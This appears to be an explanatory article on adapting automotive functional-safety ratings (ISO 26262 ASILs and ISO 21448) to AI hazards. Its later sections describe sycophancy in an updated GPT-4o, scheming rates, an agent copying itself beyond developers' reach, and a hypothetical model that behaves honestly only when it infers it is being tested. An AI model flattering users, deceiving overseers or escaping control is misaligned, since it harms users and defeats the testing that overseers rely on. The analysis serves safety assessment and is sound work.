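# Severity, exposure and controllability: automotive safety ratings applied to AI hazards

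## What automotive functional safety rates, and why it is proposed for AI

In car engineering, functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The industry's common standard for it is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under this standard, engineers rate each dangerous thing a vehicle might do if these systems malfunctioned, and the rating determines how rigorously they must design, test and review the parts involved. Some safety researchers now want a comparable rating for the hazards of advanced AI.

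### A car that brakes by itself

A car could brake hard at 120 km/h on a busy motorway while the driver's foot is off the brake pedal. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) analyses this malfunction, among others, for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It covers an ordinary hydraulic brake with antilock braking, traction control and electronic stability control, functions that allow a control module to build up brake pressure without the driver. Its list of 159 unsafe control actions includes the motorway case, in which the module raises the pressure at all wheels although the driver is not braking and no other vehicle system has requested it.

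The *hazard* in this case is unintended deceleration. A hazard is a potential source of harm, but ISO 26262 limits the term to sources caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour the designers did not intend. Engineers describe the hazard at the level of the whole vehicle. A software bug, a worn sensor and a chip design error could each make the car brake by itself, but all three count as one hazard because people in and around the car face the same unintended braking.

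The danger of sudden braking depends on where it happens. In an empty car park at walking pace, it jolts the driver, but on the motorway, the lorry behind may not stop in time. Engineers therefore pair each hazard with an *operational situation*, the circumstances in which the vehicle is in use when something goes wrong. Becker and colleagues listed 201 situations by combining speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and the presence of pedestrians. Engineers rate the combination of a hazard and a situation, which is called a *hazardous event*. In an example from the guideline volume of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), a car bucks, or jerks, as it starts to cross an intersection. The bucking is the hazard and the crossing is the situation.

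The rating combines three judgements: severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often or how long vehicles are in that situation) and controllability (how likely the driver or others at risk are to avoid the harm). A fixed table converts them into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The rating below A is QM, for quality management, which means ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements to a company's normal quality control.

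A hazard gets the worst level that any of its situations produces. Becker and colleagues identified nine hazards for the brake system, and their levels covered the whole range from QM to D. Unintended deceleration got a D. The same hazard can get different levels in different systems. Unintended yaw, where the car swings to one side, got a B in the brake analysis because the analysts assumed that the driver could still steer. That assumption doesn't hold in an analysis of the steering system, so the level may be higher there.

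The *safety goal* is the top-level requirement that addresses the hazard. Here it is to prevent unintended deceleration under all operating conditions. The goal inherits level D from the hazard, and engineers then break it down into requirements for particular parts; the whole brake system ended up with 198. ISO illustrates this process with an airbag. The hazard is that the airbag inflates when it should not, and the safety goal is to prevent it from inflating unless a crash requires it. One way to meet the goal is a redundant function that checks whether the car is in a collision. In hardware, this could mean two independent accelerometers and two independent firing circuits, with the airbag inflating only if both circuits close.

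### Where the standard came from, and where it stops

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a generic standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for the functional safety of electronic systems. The IEC meant it as a base on which each industry would build its own rules. Carmakers had reason to want their own, because IEC 61508 was designed around something like an industrial plant, where a control system runs a piece of equipment and the safety functions may sit in a separate protection system. Cars do not always allow that separation. According to ISO's 2012 guideline, a vehicle's safety depends on how the control systems themselves behave. Plants also tend to be one-offs that engineers validate after installation, whereas carmakers use parts from a chain of suppliers and have to finish validation before series production begins.

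IEC 61508 also lacked a binding scheme for classifying hazards. The car industry's scheme rates exposure and controllability as well as severity, because whether a malfunction leads to an accident depends on whether anyone is exposed at that moment and whether they can act to avoid it.

The first edition of ISO 26262 came out in November 2011 and covered passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, described it as the first comprehensive standard for the functional safety of automotive electronics and software. It is voluntary and governs the process of developing a vehicle, whereas US federal vehicle standards set pass-or-fail tests for the finished vehicle. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles. The standard now covers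 all series-production road vehicles except mopeds, but excludes unique systems in special vehicles, such as those for drivers with disabilities. A further revision is under way, and a twelve-week ballot on a new draft of the supporting-processes volume opened on 14 October 2026.

The standard does not cover electric shock, fire, smoke, radiation, toxicity and similar dangers unless a malfunction of the electronics directly causes them. It also does not cover *nominal performance*, which is how well a system does its job when everything in it works as designed. ISO's 2018 edition and 2026 draft both contain this exclusion.

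That exclusion matters in real cases of unwanted braking. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation in October 2025, covers an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks whose emergency braking system may misidentify an object and stop the vehicle unexpectedly. Honda owners have complained of a similar problem. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* says investigators reviewed 475 reports of cars braking for obstacles that were not there; three of the reports describe a crash, and there is no record of a death. The cause of the braking determines which safety standard applies, although the driver behind cannot tell the difference. If a failed sensor makes a truck brake, ISO 26262 applies. If the sensor, computer and brakes all work as designed but the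 software still mistakes a harmless object for an obstacle, the problem is one of nominal performance and falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which deals with harm that occurs without any fault.

### Effort before failure rates

The rating excludes the likelihood of the malfunction. For example, exposure measures how often cars drive in heavy motorway traffic, not how often their brakes malfunction.

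This is because engineers assign the level in the concept phase, which Becker and colleagues point out can begin before anyone knows the specifics of the design. A brake controller, for example, doesn't exist yet, so it has no failure rate. But engineers can judge what would happen if it failed, and from that work out how good it has to be.

The other reason is the nature of faults. ISO distinguishes random hardware faults, which come from wear, physical degradation and environmental stress, from systematic faults, which come from mistakes in design or specification. Engineers can estimate the rate at which sensors wear out, but a software bug is in every car from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, so it has no comparable rate. The IEC had already accepted that engineers can put reliability numbers only on the hardware side, and that systematic faults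 call for qualitative techniques and judgement, yet it stated its own integrity levels in terms of probability. An ASIL does not rest on a probability that the hazard will occur, although numerical targets appear later among the requirements engineers must meet to comply with a level.

The level determines at the outset how much *rigor* is required, meaning the amount and strength of design, verification and independent review. For an item with a safety goal at C or D, the 2012 guideline calls for a functional safety assessment, a broad evaluation of whether the item has achieved functional safety, but it has no such requirement at A. The reasoning is that engineers who work more carefully leave fewer design mistakes behind, and that the extra care should go where a mistake matters most. The level depends on more than severity, so a hazard that could kill may still rate A or QM if the situation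 is rare enough or drivers can cope with it. Becker and colleagues add that a low level does not make the hazard itself any less severe.

### From brakes to frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model can answer questions in a chat window or run as an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a task by taking many actions of its own, using tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a company's email. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to act on it, whereas an agent may already have acted.

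*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. The harm can be fairly mild. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could amplify bias or cause psychological damage. Deceptive alignment would be much worse. In that case, a model has other aims but behaves as its developers want during training and testing.

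*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be an agent that had copied itself to computers its developer could not reach. Misalignment alone is not loss of control, because people may still notice that a system is misaligned and switch it off.

The automotive vocabulary fits AI reasonably well, at least on the surface. An agent that wrongly deletes records looks like a hazard, and using that agent on a hospital's patient files looks like a hazardous event. Feakins and colleagues consider the hazardous event closely related to what AI researchers call a threat model, an account of how a system could cause harm.

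### Why AI researchers and safety engineers want the scheme

AI researchers first borrowed a different tool from safety engineering, the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic for frontier AI in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, think the AI field has adopted safety cases without enough of the engineering that should support them. In their view, developers too often justify releasing a model by saying they found nothing dangerous when they tested the finished model. Aircraft engine makers also run tests, for example with bird strikes, but their case for safety rests on decisions made throughout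 development. The York researchers want the AI field to adopt hazard analysis and risk assessment too, and integrity levels are among the tools they suggest.

Part of the appeal for AI is that the scheme derives the required effort from the consequences of failure, so it does not need a failure rate at the start. Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, for instance, reported cutting scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended aims, from over 10% to under 1%. But such test rates do not establish how often a model will misbehave outside the test, especially if it is a general-purpose system that people keep putting to new uses. Feakins and colleagues expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

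Integrity levels could also give AI developers obligations they now lack. A brake manufacturer can derive its requirements from an industry-wide standard. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI has no established equivalent. Developers set their own capability thresholds under voluntary commitments. With a shared scale, an outsider could check whether a developer's work on a model matched the hazard.

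Some AI researchers limit their safety cases to catastrophes, so they must decide how much harm counts as one. Clymer and colleagues, whose early framework later work built on, set the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask what happens to a model with badly specified goals that does less damage, and who decides. The automotive method largely avoids this problem because engineers rate every hazardous event they identify and give the mild ones a low level.

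Applying the scheme to AI raises two questions. The first is what "controllable" means for a system that chooses its actions. In a car, the word refers to people's chance of avoiding harm by reacting in time, and their reaction doesn't change the malfunction. A brake that locks by mistake does not lock harder because the driver has started to steer away. An AI agent chooses its next action using information about its surroundings, which may include the fact that someone is about to stop it. The second question is whether a hazard rating can set the rigor required for AI at all. A Level D rating on a brake controller gives engineers a definite set of requirements to follow, and developers of a frontier model with that rating would need an equally definite set.

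## How three ratings become one integrity level

Part 3 of ISO 26262 contains the table that converts the three ratings into an integrity level. Reading the table is mechanical, but choosing the class for each rating takes judgement. Experienced practitioners who rate the same event can reach results as far apart as QM and ASIL C.

### The classes and the table

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal). Exposure runs from E0 (situations so unlikely that ISO calls them "incredible") to E4 (situations that arise on almost every drive). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). An event belongs in C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, in C2 if at least 90% can, and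 in C3 if fewer than 90% can.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, reproduce the table from the standard's first edition:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
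| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The sum of the three class numbers determines each of the table's 36 cells: 6 or less gives QM, 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. An example in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* has a possibly fatal event (S3) in a fairly common situation (E3) that most drivers can handle (C2), so the sum is 8 and the level is B.

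The sum does not apply to an event rated S0, E0 or C0, which gets no ASIL whatever its other two ratings are. For example, S0, E4 and C3 add up to 7, but the event gets no ASIL because S0 means that nobody can get hurt.

Half of the 36 combinations of severity, exposure and controllability are rated QM. Only one is rated D, the top level, and it requires the worst class on all three scales. Events that cause light injuries never rate above B. An event in the worst classes for severity (S3) and controllability (C3) rates only A if its exposure is very low (E1).

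### Why adding works

Risk normally involves multiplication. Kemmann (2015), in *SAHARA*, a doctoral thesis on making these ratings more systematic, writes the risk behind the scheme as

risk = λ × E × C × S

where λ is the rate at which the system fails, E the probability of being in the situation, C the chance that people do not avert the harm, and S how bad the harm is.

Suppose cars spend 20% of their time in some situation (E4), and half of the people involved would fail to avoid the harm (C3). A malfunction at a random moment then leads to harm one time in ten. If cars spend only 2% of their time there (E3), the probability falls to one in a hundred. It also falls to one in a hundred if exposure stays at 20% but only 5% of people would fail to avoid the harm (C2). Either change divides the probability by ten and lowers the sum of the class numbers by one. When each class stands for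 ten times the probability of the one below, the class numbers work like logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

According to Electronic Design, ISO describes the step between neighbouring classes of exposure and controllability as an order of magnitude but doesn't specify whether that means a factor of two or ten. ISO's examples suggest ten, according to the article.

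The real steps between classes are less regular than that. Each class covers a range, so a situation that takes up 11% of driving time and one that takes up 90% are both rated E4, although the second is about eight times as common. C3 ranges from events that slightly more than a tenth of drivers would fail to control to events that nobody could control. Engineers can also rate exposure by how often a situation occurs instead of how long it lasts. E2 then means a few times a year and E3 means once a month or more, so going from three times a year to twelve moves a situation up one class with a fourfold increase.

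Severity classes describe kinds of injury, so no natural numerical factor separates them. The table still trades severity against exposure and controllability at a fixed rate. An S3 event at E3 gets the same level as an S2 event at E4, so in effect a possibly fatal injury counts as ten times as bad as a severe but probably survivable one. That is a value judgement, and ISO does not spell out the criteria behind it. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard states neither the level of risk it accepts nor how much each ASIL must reduce the risk.

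The failure rate λ is in the formula but not in the table. Kemmann explains that the integrity level takes its place. If exposure, controllability and severity together make the risk ten times as large, the system has to fail a tenth as often to keep the risk the same. So each step up from A to D in effect requires dangerous failures to occur roughly a tenth as often. This logic fits hardware that wears out, but not software bugs, which have no such rate.

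### Hard braking in two situations

If a car brakes by itself on a busy motorway with a lorry close behind, the collision could kill someone (S3). Motorway traffic makes up a large share of driving (E4). The driver of the braking car can do little, so controllability depends mostly on the lorry driver, who may be too close to stop (C3). The three ratings add up to 10, which gives integrity level D.

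In a car park at walking pace, the worst likely outcome is a light injury (S1), and the driver behind only has to stop (C1). Parking is part of almost every drive (E4). The ratings add up to 6, which gives QM. The table below adds two variations on the motorway case. All the ratings are illustrative.

| Situation | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy motorway, lorry close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
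| Busy motorway, at least 90% of following drivers can avoid a collision | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Icy motorway, a few times a year | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Car park at walking pace | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |

The safety goal takes the highest of these levels, which is D. If the analysts judge the drivers behind to be better able to avoid harm, and nothing else changes, the level drops to C.

Published analyses differ by about this much. Becker and colleagues gave unintended deceleration a D, which requires some situation to get the top class on every scale. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024) gave a C to an emergency braking system that brakes as hard as it can at highway speed for an obstacle that isn't there. Every C in the table is one class away from the D, so the two ratings differ by one class on one scale. The teams were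 analysing different systems, and both may be right.

The ASIL also depends on how narrowly the analyst defines each situation. An analyst could replace "busy motorway" with ten narrower situations, such as a busy motorway in rain at night, each taking up a tenth of the time. Each would rate about one exposure class lower, so the ASIL would drop from D to C although the car was no safer. ISO forbids making the list of situations so detailed that it leads to an "inappropriate lowering" of the ASIL. Kemmann interprets this to mean that a situation should include only the details needed for the hazard to cause an accident. For example, rain belongs in the description if the collision would not happen on a dry road.

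### A test of whether experts agree

Khastgir and colleagues ran a workshop to see how consistently practitioners apply the scheme. The twelve participants came from Europe and North America. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in the international committee discussions on ISO 26262, and four were engineers who used its principles in their development work. Nine worked for suppliers, two for carmakers and one in research.

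They rated a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. The organisers told them to assume that the passenger car standard applied to it. The two hazardous events were the pod hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking when it should not.

The participants sat in three groups of four. In each of four rounds, every group had 25 minutes to agree on severity, exposure and controllability for the same two events. The organisers reshuffled the groups after rounds one and three but kept one moderator at each table.

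After round two, the researchers gave participants a set of rules. These set severity by the type of obstacle and the speeds involved, and controllability by braking strength, distance, time to collision and the pod's speed. For instance, hitting a slow-moving pedestrian at more than 16 km/h was rated S2. Participants could interpret the rules but not question their validity. There were no rules for exposure, because the researchers and the separate group of experts with whom they had analysed the pod expected that participants would almost certainly agree on E4.

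The groups arrived at these levels:

| Round | Rule-set | Pod travels into pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two steps apart | Three different levels, up to two steps apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two steps apart | A, A, A |

The widest gap came in round two, when two groups gave the pedestrian event a C and the third gave it QM. All three had rated its severity S3, so they must have disagreed about exposure, controllability or both. At S3, the exposure and controllability class numbers add up to 6 for a C and to at most 3 for QM. Unless the third group used a zero class, its total was at least three lower than the others'. If each class is a factor of ten, a gap of three is roughly a thousandfold difference in probability.

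For the pedestrian event, exposure ratings varied more between groups than severity or controllability ratings did, even though exposure was supposed to be constant. The groups stayed the same in rounds two and three, and none changed its exposure ratings. When the organisers asked about the differences, one group attributed them to experience and training. Another thought that people from different cultures understood severity and exposure differently and needed to know where the pod would operate.

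The rule-set helped less than the authors had hoped. After the groups received it, their controllability ratings spread further apart for both events. The organisers had shortened the rules for the workshop, leaving out factors such as the type of collision, and the participants filled the gaps with their own assumptions. Even the full agreement on the braking event's integrity level in round four is weaker than it looks. Two groups gave the event the same severity rating as each other in every round, but the third went from S1 to S2, then S3, then back to S2. The authors caution that the individual ratings show a different pattern from the integrity level.

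Three groups that followed the rules faithfully could still have agreed on a doubtful rating. With strong brakes and an obstacle less than six metres and less than a second away, the rules put a pod travelling at 11 to 16 km/h in C1 but a slower one in C2. It is hard to see why the faster pod should be easier to control.

The study is too small to estimate how often engineers disagree. Its twelve participants produced 24 levels, which were not independent because people carried their arguments from one table to the next. No group did all four rounds without the rules, so practice alone could explain why the ratings moved closer together. The participants also had less information than a real project team would, and they were applying a scheme written for cars with drivers to a pod without one. The workshop does show that experts using the same rating table can reach different levels, since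 members of the standard's own committee circle split between QM and C.

### The pull toward lower levels

Such disagreements could raise or lower a rating, but cost favors lower ones. Khastgir and colleagues write that the car industry is always driven toward lower ASILs to keep development costs down, and that this bias can make ratings inconsistent. One of their examples is a test that compares the finished code with the model it came from. ISO highly recommends it at ASILs C and D, and the test adds considerably to the cost.

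They offer no figures on how often the pull changes a rating, and the workshop could not measure it because nobody there had a budget to protect. But the scheme leaves room for it. According to Electronic Design's article, ISO's detailed class definitions are informative, not binding. A controllability of C2 means that 90% of drivers can "usually" avoid the harm, but the company has to decide which drivers to count and what "usually" means. Exposure also depends on the market, since black ice on a bridge is more common in Manitoba than in Florida. When two classes are both defensible, a team can choose the cheaper one without breaking any rule.

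Shared reference ratings reduce that freedom. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) recommends taking exposure values from standard tables, such as those of the German carmakers' association VDA. Kemmann describes how carmakers and suppliers settle such values in laborious meetings. The resulting lists are short and include no check that their entries are consistent. A narrow situation should never get a higher exposure than the broader one that contains it, but free-text descriptions make this impossible to verify automatically.

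The engineering society SAE published J2980, a recommended practice for the whole rating. The current edition, SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), gives a method and worked results. It covers only collisions caused by systems that control the vehicle's motion, such as brakes and steering. The committee chose these systems because their hazards generally get the highest levels. The 2018 edition was also limited to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes, but the scope of the 2023 edition no longer includes that limit.

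The original 2015 version of the SAE document had one table for severity, based on speed and collision type. Khastgir and colleagues criticized it because, in their view, it offered no guidance on exposure or controllability, the two scales that must account for the gap between C and QM in their workshop. While SAE was still drafting the document, Electronic Design predicted that it would narrow the range of assumptions engineers could make, but that they would still have to make some.

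### Trained reviewers and language models

More recent evidence suggests engineers can agree fairly well under better conditions. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 rated cases from industrial projects, all involving a car that produces unrequested drive force. Two functional safety engineers reviewed each case independently, after training on the definitions and difficult examples. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

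That agreement is far higher than in the workshop, but the task was easier. The reviewers were checking other engineers' ratings, and an existing rating tends to anchor reviewers. The 90% also includes agreement on written descriptions of the hazard. It is therefore weak evidence of how often two engineers would independently choose the same classes.

Wu and colleagues then had nine language models rate 1,000 of the cases. Each model received three worked examples and chose the classes, and the standard table gave the level. The researchers scored the results with macro-F1, a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones and equals 1 for perfect answers. The best model reached 0.261. A crude set of hand-written rules scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Controllability was especially hard to rate. The hand-written rules for it could output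 only C0 or C2, yet they scored higher than 13 of the 18 combinations.

One of the errors shows that a single wrong rating can change the integrity level by two levels. A car is slowing down at 40 km/h as it approaches an intersection, and a vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated the event S3, E4 and C1, which gives level B. They chose C1 because the distance left the driver a realistic chance to react. A model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability C3, which raised the level to D.

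The models also erred in the opposite direction, giving QM to 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may be out of date. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found a similar tendency in cybersecurity, where five models gave consistently lower average ratings than senior and specialist experts.

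Companies have a reason to use such tools anyway. In the study by Abbaspour and colleagues, four engineers using a generative AI system finished an analysis in 20 hours and identified more hazards than four others, who took 100 hours by hand. The study compared the teams' time and coverage, but not the ratings they gave to the same hazards.

An integrity level that is too high is more likely to be caught than one that is too low. A D that should be a B costs the company money, so someone is likely to question it. A QM that should be a C saves money and triggers no further work under ISO 26262, so people have fewer chances to notice the mistake.

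## Faults and flawed intentions: which standard would misalignment fall under?

A hazard rated QM needs no further work under ISO 26262, but it may need some under ISO 21448, the companion standard for harm that occurs without a fault. Misalignment seems to belong under ISO 21448, since a misaligned model can run on hardware and software that work as built. But ISO 26262 defines malfunctions broadly enough that misalignment could also count as one.

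### What each standard covers

Under ISO 26262, whether behaviour is unintended depends on the system's "design intent". Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this assumes a system is safe if it perfectly carries out that intent. Sometimes the intent itself is unsafe. In one of their examples, a company programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is illegal. The software did what its designers wanted, and this led to a safety recall.

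Designers can also leave something out. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured the safety of a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, and gives potholes as an example of such an omission. If nobody wrote down that the car must slow for potholes, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction, and the work under ISO 26262 will never produce a requirement about them.

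ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these cases. Its subject, SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*. These can be insufficiencies of specification, where the description of what the system should do is wrong or incomplete, or performance insufficiencies, which are technical limitations such as a camera's short range in fog. Either kind leads to dangerous behaviour only when a *triggering condition*, a specific feature of the scenario, activates it.

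A performance insufficiency and an insufficiency of specification can occur in the same scene, even when nothing in the car has broken. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated car driving behind a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof. The car can't see the ice properly, so it follows too closely, which is a performance insufficiency. When the ice falls, the car swerves as its designers specified and endangers a vehicle in the next lane, which is an insufficiency of specification.

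ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as drivers who stop paying attention while the car steers. It excludes cyberattacks, which have their own standard, and deliberate abuse. The summary in GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, gives the example of a driver who uses a fake hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, since both originate in design decisions. It covers the insufficiencies in a separate standard because they need different measures. A programmer can remove a bug permanently, but according to Werling and colleagues, no current perception system can locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre in all conditions. Engineers can therefore only make such errors rarer.

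### Four areas and a test target

Engineers working under ISO 21448 sort scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They make known hazardous scenarios less dangerous by changing the design, for example with a better sensor or a limit on where the feature works. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of an area represents how many scenarios it contains, not how risky they are. A long list of solved cases is therefore weak evidence of how much danger remains. Engineers have to evaluate the known scenarios directly and use statistical testing to argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. After release, they keep monitoring the vehicles on the road.

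The standard keeps the severity and controllability scales of ISO 26262 but uses them only to decide whether a hazardous event needs attention. If either rating is zero, engineers document the reason. If both are above zero, they must set an *acceptance criterion*, the level of remaining risk they consider reasonable. The standard has no ASIL, and this step does not use exposure. Putze and colleagues think this could be called a regression from ISO 26262, and they found no explanation for it in the standard. Severity can still affect the acceptance criterion, because a company may set a stricter one for deaths than for bruises.

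A *validation target* is the amount of evidence needed to show that the system meets the criterion. ISO 21448 permits qualitative criteria, but an annex also gives a numerical example, which Putze and colleagues reproduce:

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

Here A is the acceptable rate of a given injury and R is the rate at which the car behaves dangerously. The other terms are the probabilities that the car is in a situation where the behavior can cause harm, that nobody prevents it, and that the harm is as severe as the criterion describes.

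Suppose a company accepts one serious injury from unwanted braking per 100 million hours. Suppose also that another vehicle is close behind in a tenth of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in a tenth of those, and a tenth of the collisions cause a serious injury. The car may then brake wrongly once per 100,000 hours. The annex gives the necessary testing time as −ln(1 − α)/R, where α is the desired confidence and R is the acceptable rate of unwanted braking. At 95% confidence, the car must run for about 300,000 hours without braking wrongly.

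The formula closely resembles Kemmann's for the ASIL table, but here engineers have to demonstrate the rate by testing. Putze and colleagues object that the example allows for only one dangerous behaviour, although several may cause the same injury. The example also takes the three probabilities from field data, as if the car had no influence on them, but a car that routes itself onto motorways more often will spend more time behind lorries.

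### A QM-rated component that can still cause a crash

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers who treat QM-rated components as irrelevant to safety are mistaken, especially when the components use AI. An event rated S1 and C1 gets QM even if the situation arises on every drive, but ISO 21448 still applies because both ratings are above zero.

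Their main example is hands-off driving, in which the car steers while the driver supervises. The feature's *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions under which it is designed to work, includes only roads such as motorways with clear lane markings. A QM-rated AI component checks whether the car is on such a road. If the car is on a similar road close to a motorway, the component may wrongly report that it is on the motorway. The car then offers to steer, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

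The Qualcomm team rated this event S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and gives QM. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings require an assessment of the remaining risk. For the example, the team assumed that this risk was too high and worked out requirements for the component. It would have to combine GPS, camera and radar data and calculate, at least five times a second, a confidence score for whether the car is inside the ODD. If the score fell below 0.80, the car would have to start alerting the driver and slowing down within a tenth of a second.

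The excessive risk in the example is an assumption, so the example is not evidence of how often QM-rated components cause crashes. The QM rating is also open to question. Drivers who have let go of the wheel because the car indicated they could may react late, and a controllability rating of C3 would raise the level to ASIL A. Even if the QM rating is correct, it determines only how much work ISO 26262 requires.

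### A model that learned to flatter

AI developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it out line by line, which makes it harder to say what the model's design is and when the model has departed from it.

Some AI failures are ordinary faults. A memory error on a server might corrupt a few of the numbers that make up a model and cause a hospital's AI agent to delete the wrong patient's file. This is a random hardware fault, and ISO 26262 already has suitable measures for it, such as error-detecting memory and independent checks.

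A badly specified training objective is different. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

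According to OpenAI, the training rewarded answers that users liked, and the model learned to give them. This explanation involves no broken hardware or coding error. In ISO 21448 terms, the problem is an insufficiency of specification, because the scores did not capture what OpenAI wanted. The company named risks involving mental health and emotional over-reliance but reported no particular injury, so the case is stronger evidence of dangerous behaviour without a fault than of harm.

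The hazard was also known. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that could have delayed the release measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Engineers following ISO 21448 would have had to evaluate a known hazardous scenario before release. OpenAI instead recognised the problem within two days by monitoring the released model.

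This could still be called a malfunction. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. GPT-4o deviated from the design described there, even though it did what its training scores rewarded. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the episode a "personality bug" and compared OpenAI's account to a report on a service outage. Putze and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in cars. ISO 21448 defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality, although what society demands, what engineers intend and what they write down can all differ. An AI model's written description and training objective can also differ, and the choice between them determines which standard applies.

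### Learned goals and deception

A model can also learn the wrong goal from correct training. Suppose developers train a hospital agent to remove double bookings from appointment lists. In all the training lists, a patient whose name appears twice has been booked twice by mistake, so the agent is rewarded for the right deletions. But the goal it learns is a list without repeated names. Once deployed, it cancels one of two appointments that a patient needs.

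The patient with two appointments is a triggering condition, and the methods of ISO 21448 suit the problem well. Engineers can search for lists unlike the training lists, turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones and retrain the agent. The underlying insufficiency is harder to classify. The specification was right, so the insufficiency should be one of performance, which ISO defines as a limitation of technical capability. But the agent has learned a different goal from the one specified, and it may be fully capable of telling the two kinds of booking apart.

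The methods stop working when a model deceives deliberately. A model might report its actions honestly whenever it infers that developers are checking, and conceal some of them when it infers that nobody is. The triggering condition is the absence of a test. Engineers can stage situations that look unobserved, but they can't be sure that the model takes them for real. The formula for testing time assumes that dangerous behaviour occurs at random and at the same rate in testing as in use. If the model behaves well because it is being tested, 300,000 hours without an incident provide almost no evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

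ISO 26262's definition fits this case better, since deception is clearly not part of the design intent, but its remedies fit less well. Careful specification and code review prevent systematic faults because people wrote the design and can find their mistakes in it, but nobody wrote the deceptive aim into the model.

### "Drive safely from A to B"

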